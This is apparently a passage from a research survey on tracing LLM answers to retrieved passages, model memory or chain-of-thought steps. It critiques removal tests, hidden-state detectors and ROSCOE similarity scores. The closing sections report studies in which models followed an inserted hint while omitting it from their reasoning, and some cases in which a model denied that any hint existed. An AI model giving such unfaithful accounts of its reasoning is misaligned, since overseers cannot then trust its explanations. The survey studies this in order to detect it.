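Here $A_d$ is the share of the top *d* passages that the two rankings have in common, and ρ sets how quickly the weight falls further down the list. The researchers used ρ = 0.5, so agreement on the top passage alone accounts for half the score. Identical rankings score 1, and rankings that differ only in the order of their top two passages score 0.5.

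The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so at the lower end the rankings before and after training were barely more similar than random orderings. The three methods that use probabilities also gave lower scores after training, while *TokenShapley*'s scores changed only slightly. But its rankings were not especially stable, at 0.42 to 0.46.

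The researchers count this instability as a failure because, they argue, a passage that contributes to the answer still does so after the model has learned the same information. This is reasonable if "contributes" means that the passage contains knowledge needed for the answer. But if it means that the model depends on the passage, the ranking should change, because the extra training made the model less dependent on some passages. A removal test that gave the same scores before and after the extra training would measure dependence badly. The study also doesn't report how much the rankings shift after training on unrelated texts, which would show how much of the change comes from the overlap.

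The other main test measured whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from those it hadn't. For *AttriBoT* and *TokenShapley*, the researchers labelled a passage as new if it received at least an equal share of the credit, and as already learned otherwise. For the other two methods, they used a similar rule that also accounts for how well the model answers with no documents. All four methods were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the best result was 0.52.

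This result is less damaging than it looks because the test includes only questions that the model could answer without documents after the extra training but not before. The model may need none of the six passages to answer these, so removing a new passage may have as little effect as removing a familiar one. The labels record where a passage came from, which may not match how the model used it.

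### Support that a removal test hides

The study's example of a hidden source is a passage about pandas, a library for the programming language Python. The passage correctly states that the command `df.append()` works in version 1.x. Suppose a model that has never learned this gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.10 without it. The passage's score is log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. For a model that knows the library well, the probabilities might be 0.92 and 0.88, and the score drops to 0.04. The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases, and its cosine similarity with the answer is the same.

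| Passage | Similarity to the answer | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Supports an answer the model did not know | high | large |
| Supports an answer the model already knew | high | near zero |
| Has nothing to do with the answer | low | near zero |

Removal measures whether the model needed a passage, but it can give good evidence the same score as irrelevant text. A system that discards passages with low removal scores may therefore discard the document a reader needs to check the answer. Similarity keeps that document but doesn't show whether the model needed it, so a system that relies on similarity may present a remembered answer as one the model took from the document. The "model knowledge" share in *LMLineage* doesn't help, because it is near zero for any close match.

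Using both measures can separate the three cases in the table, but an entailment model or a person still has to confirm that a similar passage supports the answer. Running the model once with no documents also helps. If the answer remains likely, the model probably learned it in training. If the answer becomes unlikely even though removing any single passage had little effect, several passages probably contain the same information.

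If removing a passage has almost no effect on the output, that shows only that the model did not need the passage. When a fact is in both the prompt and the weights, the model may well have read it from the prompt in the original run and recalled it from the weights only when the passage was missing. A removal test cannot determine which source the model used in the original run, because it compares that run with a different one.

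### Looking for memory in the hidden states

Several researchers have therefore tried to detect reliance on memory from the model's hidden states. To train such a detector, they need examples where the source of the answer is known. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) creates these examples with prompts that contradict something the model learned, so the answer shows whether the model relied on the prompt or its memory.

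Brink and colleagues avoid conflict between a model's memory and the passage by making the answer available from only one of them. They first test whether the model can name a person, place or other entity without seeing the Wikipedia passage about it. If it can, they remove the name from the passage so that the model has to recall it; otherwise, they leave the name in for the model to read. Their best classifiers for telling recall from reading reached an F1 of 0.95 to 0.96, averaged over the two classes, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explains only part of that performance.

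Accuracy this high would be very useful, but neither way of making examples covers prompts that contain an answer the model has already memorized. A classifier trained on Brink and colleagues' data has learned to distinguish recalling an answer that isn't in the prompt from reading one that the model hasn't memorized. When the answer is both in the prompt and memorized, the classifier's prediction may still be right, but researchers can't check it from the answer alone.

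Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, study prompts in which the document and the model's memory may agree. They run a model with and without a document and compare its hidden states at the last token. For each layer ℓ, they compute

$$(h_\ell^{c}-h_\ell^{0})\cdot v_\ell$$

where $h_\ell^{c}$ is the state with the document, $h_\ell^{0}$ is the state without it, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then uses the results to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

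Across nine models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, averaging 0.84. Yu and colleagues also tried features that don't use hidden states: the cosine distance between the embeddings of the outputs with and without the document, and the change in next-token probabilities. Together these averaged only 0.58, so comparing the embeddings of a model's outputs is a poor way to tell whether it has seen a document before.

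The method detects whether a model was exposed to a document in training. A model that trained on a document can still read a particular answer from the prompt instead of relying on memory. Yu and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not establish which source an individual answer came from.

Even detecting exposure is uncertain. The main test uses Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as examples of training data and passages from after February 2018 as examples of unseen text. But Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so it could easily have trained on many of the later passages. The classifier may partly be distinguishing older articles from newer ones. Yu and colleagues found that matching the passages by topic changed the results by no more than 0.06, but this does not rule out an effect of age.

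The method also did well on excerpts from books, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, but did no better than chance on the MIMIR dataset, where the seen and unseen documents came from different collections. The paper's figures for Llama-3.1-8B on the Wikipedia passages vary between 0.78 and 0.96, even though it describes the task as the same. A version that learns the direction $v_\ell$ from labelled examples scored 0.97 to 0.98 on three models, but the evaluation apparently included those same examples, which would inflate the scores.

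Yu and colleagues call for experiments that force a model to use either the prompt or its memory, so that the true source is known. Brink and colleagues come close, but they force the choice by removing the other source. None of these detectors has been checked against a known source for answers that the model could have taken from either the prompt or its memory.

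## Matching reasoning steps to the problem statement

When a model solves a problem, the answer may not be in any document. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. These steps look like an explanation, and one can try to check them as one would check a summary, by matching each step to a sentence of the problem. Unlike a summary, which should add nothing to its source, a chain of thought has to add something to solve the problem.

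### Scoring a step by its best match

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, developed a set of automatic scores for such chains, many of them based on embeddings. One of the simplest, Faithfulness-Step, finds the problem sentence $s_j$ most similar to each step $h_i$ and rescales the cosine so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1+\max_j\cos(h_i,s_j)}{2}$$

The chain's score is the average of these values over all its steps. A cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.8, and a step with no resemblance to the problem, whose cosine is 0, still gets 0.5.

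Suppose the problem is "The museum shop had 12 posters on Monday morning. It sold 5 of them before lunch. How many posters were left in the afternoon?" Two reasoning chains begin with the same two steps but end differently. The cosine similarities are invented.

| Step | Best cosine | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| The shop started with 12 posters. | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| It sold 5. | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correct ending: So 7 remain. | 0.30 | 0.65 |
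| Wrong ending: So 5 posters were left in the afternoon. | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The correct chain averages 0.83 and the wrong one 0.92. The wrong ending scores well because it repeats the words of the question. "So 7 posters were left in the afternoon" would score about as well, so the score depends mostly on phrasing and hardly on the subtraction.

The same thing happened in the tests by Golovneva and colleagues. One problem asked for the cost of two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies, plus a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The model counted only one of each item and arrived at $17 instead of $29. Its reasoning chain received 0.801 on a version of the score that also matches individual tokens, among the highest values in the dataset.

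Correct reasoning can also score badly. In one story, the narrator wraps a tie for Father's Day, and the model had to say whether the present was for Christmas. The model answered that this was incorrect "because it was Father's Day" and got a Faithfulness-Step score of 0.635, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.27. Another chain from the same dataset, about someone cooking an omelette, scored higher, at 0.776, even though it mentioned a nurse who does not appear in the story.

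### Agreement with human labels

Golovneva and colleagues had five experts mark the errors in 151 to 210 model-written reasoning chains from each of five datasets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and DROP contains questions that require counting or simple sums based on a passage. In e-SNLI, the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another. CosmosQA and SemEval contain questions about everyday stories.

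They measured agreement with Somers' D. For a given type of error, it compares chains that have the error with chains that don't:

$$D=P(\text{chain without the error scores higher})-P(\text{it scores lower})$$

A D of 1 means the chain without the error always scores higher, and a D of 0 means the scores do no better than chance. A negative D means chains with the error tend to score higher. Without ties, D is twice the AUROC minus 1, so a D of 0.50 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

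These are the results for Faithfulness-Step, with † marking those that are statistically significant:

| Error | DROP | GSM8K | e-SNLI | CosmosQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the source | 0.50† | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Faulty logic | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.29† | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Redundant information | −0.57† | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| Missing step | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.40† | −0.01 | 0.12 |

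Only four of the 20 results are significant, and two of those are in the wrong direction. On DROP, chains with redundant information usually scored higher than the others, probably because text copied from the passage matches it perfectly. For example, a model asked about the order of events in a Russian military campaign copied out most of the passage. This chain scored 0.966 on a related measure that also includes how much of the source the chain covers.

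On e-SNLI, the score helped identify chains with missing steps, but ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, did better, with a D of 0.56. Missing steps were the most common error in all five datasets and affected about half of the chains in DROP and CosmosQA.

The paper's summary is more favourable, reporting correlations between 0.34 and 0.58 for the family of scores that includes Faithfulness-Step. These are the highest values for each dataset, taken across all scores in the family and all types of error. In four of the five datasets, the highest value comes from a score that detects redundancy by comparing the steps with each other rather than with the problem.

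Results on artificial errors were also much better. Golovneva and colleagues altered correct solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. With an existing encoder, SimCSE, Faithfulness-Step had a D of only 0.07 when they replaced a number and 0.14 when they negated a step. They then trained SimCSE to place a problem close to its correct solution and far from solutions altered in these ways, which raised D to 0.38 for replaced numbers and 0.61 for negated steps. The same trained encoder produced the near-chance GSM8K results in the table. As with Sinha's hallucination checks, success on artificial errors did not carry over to errors that models made themselves.

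### Why inference leaves little trace in the matrix

The step "So 7 remain" follows from the first two sentences of the poster problem together, but not from either alone. A similarity matrix compares the step with each sentence separately, so it has no cell for the step and both sentences. Embedding the two sentences as one segment would add that cell, but the segment would be about as close to "So 17 remain", which adds the numbers instead of subtracting them. Encoders are also weak at telling numbers apart.

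Most steps in a long chain build on earlier steps, not directly on the problem. A program could add the earlier steps to the matrix as possible sources, but a close match between two steps may only mean that the model is repeating itself. ROSCOE's repetition scores penalize such matches. A correct solution about potted plants scored 0.001 because its steps were worded alike, about as low as chains that did repeat themselves.

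A missing step has no row in the matrix, so leaving one out can raise the score. If the correct poster chain stopped before "So 7 remain", its average would rise from 0.83 to 0.92, the same as the wrong chain's. Reordering the steps doesn't change the score, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Golovneva and colleagues' results show how much the choice of comparison text matters. For GSM8K, they also matched the steps to a correct worked solution, using the same encoder and averaging formula as for Faithfulness-Step.

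| Error in GSM8K | Chains with the error | D, compared with the problem | D, compared with a worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the problem | 56 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Faulty logic | 57 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| Missing step | 81 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

A worked solution includes the derived statements, so a correct inference can resemble one of them. Comparing reasoning steps with a worked solution is useful for research, but a user who had the solution would have little need for the model's answer. The comparison also doesn't help with every task. On e-SNLI, comparing chains with a human explanation still gave a D of −0.05 for faulty logic.

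### Methods that test the inference

*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) checks the inference itself. It splits each step into claims and uses an entailment model to estimate whether the step's premises imply its conclusion. It also checks whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or an earlier conclusion. The chain's score is that of its weakest step, so good steps can't make up for a bad one. Scoring by the weakest step would not fix Faithfulness-Step, because the lowest-scoring step may be the correct inference, as in the poster problem.

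They compared their method with ROSCOE on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with step-by-step deductions, after altering some of the intermediate conclusions. The table shows the best D for each group of scores.

| Alteration | ROSCOE, similarity to the source | ROSCOE, contradiction | *ReCEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Negated conclusion | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

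Similarity was fairly good at detecting invented content, which is often off-topic, but a model trained to recognise contradictions was twice as good at detecting negation. These alterations are also artificial. Prasad and colleagues report a smaller improvement, from 0.28 to 0.36, in assessing the overall quality of model-written chains on GSM8K.

A second score in *ReCEval* measures how much a step helps to predict the answer by comparing the answer's log-probability with and without the step, as in the removal tests. "So 7 remain" should therefore score well, even though steps like it get low similarity scores, while a step that only repeats the problem should score close to 0. But the probabilities come from separately trained T5 models, so a high score shows that the step helps those models predict the answer, not that the original model used it.

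*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), distinguishes groundedness from validity. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information given, and valid if it contains no error of inference. If the problem states that Einstein died in 1955, a step that gives 1965 is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the same step is invalid. Matching steps to the problem can at best test groundedness. The survey lists eight common kinds of step evaluator, including entailment models and language models used as judges, but not embedding similarity.

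*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking steps mechanically wherever possible, instead of judging whether they look plausible. A calculator can confirm that 12 − 5 is 7 without comparing any sentences. A correct answer does not show that the steps are valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a study of olympiad-level mathematics in which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8%.

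### From resemblance to influence

Similarity can also link the steps to the model's conclusion, raising the question of which ones determined it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 60 questions from the AIME mathematics competition to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and sampled 64 chains per question from each. They started a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, and embedded each step and the conclusion with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

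The first step was the most similar to the conclusion, and similarity declined gradually over the later steps. Liao and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the first step may strongly influence whether the model reaches the right answer.

The pattern could also arise because the first step and the conclusion often both restate the problem, which would make them similar regardless of the steps between them. The encoder also truncates text after 256 tokens by default, so its embedding of a long first step may cover little beyond the restatement. Comparing each step with the problem statement as well would show how much of the similarity comes from shared subject matter.

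Liao and colleagues next made each model answer from its first step alone. When that early answer was wrong, accuracy on the final answer was 40% lower on average for the DeepSeek model. The correlation between the correctness of the two answers was 0.60. This supports the hypothesis better than similarity does, but question difficulty could explain part of the correlation, since a hard question makes both answers more likely to be wrong. The drop in accuracy remained large within each of three difficulty levels, though questions at the same level still vary in difficulty.

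In their third test, an intervention, they took a correct conclusion, removed the sentences that directly gave the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain as if it were the first step. In a second version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy after the correct text | Accuracy after the altered text |
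|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Changing a number lowered accuracy by 66 percentage points for one model and 34 for the other, so the text at the start of a chain can have a large effect on the answer. Similarity alone could not have shown this, because the two versions differ only in a number and an encoder would place both at nearly the same distance from any conclusion.

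But the intervention doesn't fully test the hypothesis. The altered text was a nearly complete solution, not a first step the model had written in the ordinary way. Liao and colleagues made no matching change to the middle or end of a chain, so the test can't show that the first step matters more than the others. They later built a benchmark in which models get a question with a faulty first step. Across eight models, performance fell by at most 11.4%, a much smaller effect than in the earlier test.

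The hypothesis was still useful in practice. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings for each question and continued only the most promising ones, which reduced computation by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. They chose the openings using a model trained to score reasoning steps, not similarity.

### Whether the written reasoning determined the answer

Correctly matching an answer to a written reasoning step shows how the model reached the answer only if the model relied on that step. To test this, a researcher can ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint such as "I think the answer is B" the second time. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning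 it in their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model denied in its reasoning that there was any hint, although the hint had affected its answer.

In such a case, matching the answer to the chain of thought would lead the reader to an argument for B that may have been written to fit the hint. Matching the answer to the prompt would probably find the hint but couldn't show whether the model had used it.

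Models differ in how often they disclose a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which three models trained for reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The experiment used only one set of questions and one type of hint, which appeals to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Researchers can also alter a step and let the model continue, as Liao and colleagues did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a girl with five apples buys three more, so the correct total is 8. The altered step has her buying seven, for a total of 12. The model can respond in three ways:

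- It continues with 12, so the answer depends on the written step.
- It continues with 8 as if nothing had changed, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the step.
- It points out the mistake and returns to 8. The model has used the step's text, but it can recover the right number from the problem.

The last two give the same answer for different reasons, so counting changed answers can't tell them apart. Similarity wouldn't reliably separate any of the three, because every continuation is about the girl's total number of apples and would closely match the altered step.

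Later steps can also hide the effect of an alteration if they repeat the original number. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by removing everything after the altered step.

For easy tasks, an answer may hardly depend on the reasoning steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled as positive or negative. The paper's measure of how much the answer depends on individual steps, called necessity, was only 14.1% with the standard prompt.

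The researchers then told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only to 15.4%, too small a difference to be meaningful with 100 examples. A matching program would have more steps to link to the answer, although the answer depended on them hardly more than before. Another prompt, which asked the model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one, raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

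Linking an answer to a written step can therefore mislead if the written reasoning differs from the computation that produced the answer. The difference is probably smaller on hard problems, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work from 2025 in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. One quick check is to ask the model for the answer without written reasoning. If it can't solve the problem that way, the steps probably matter, and altering them one at a time can show which ones.
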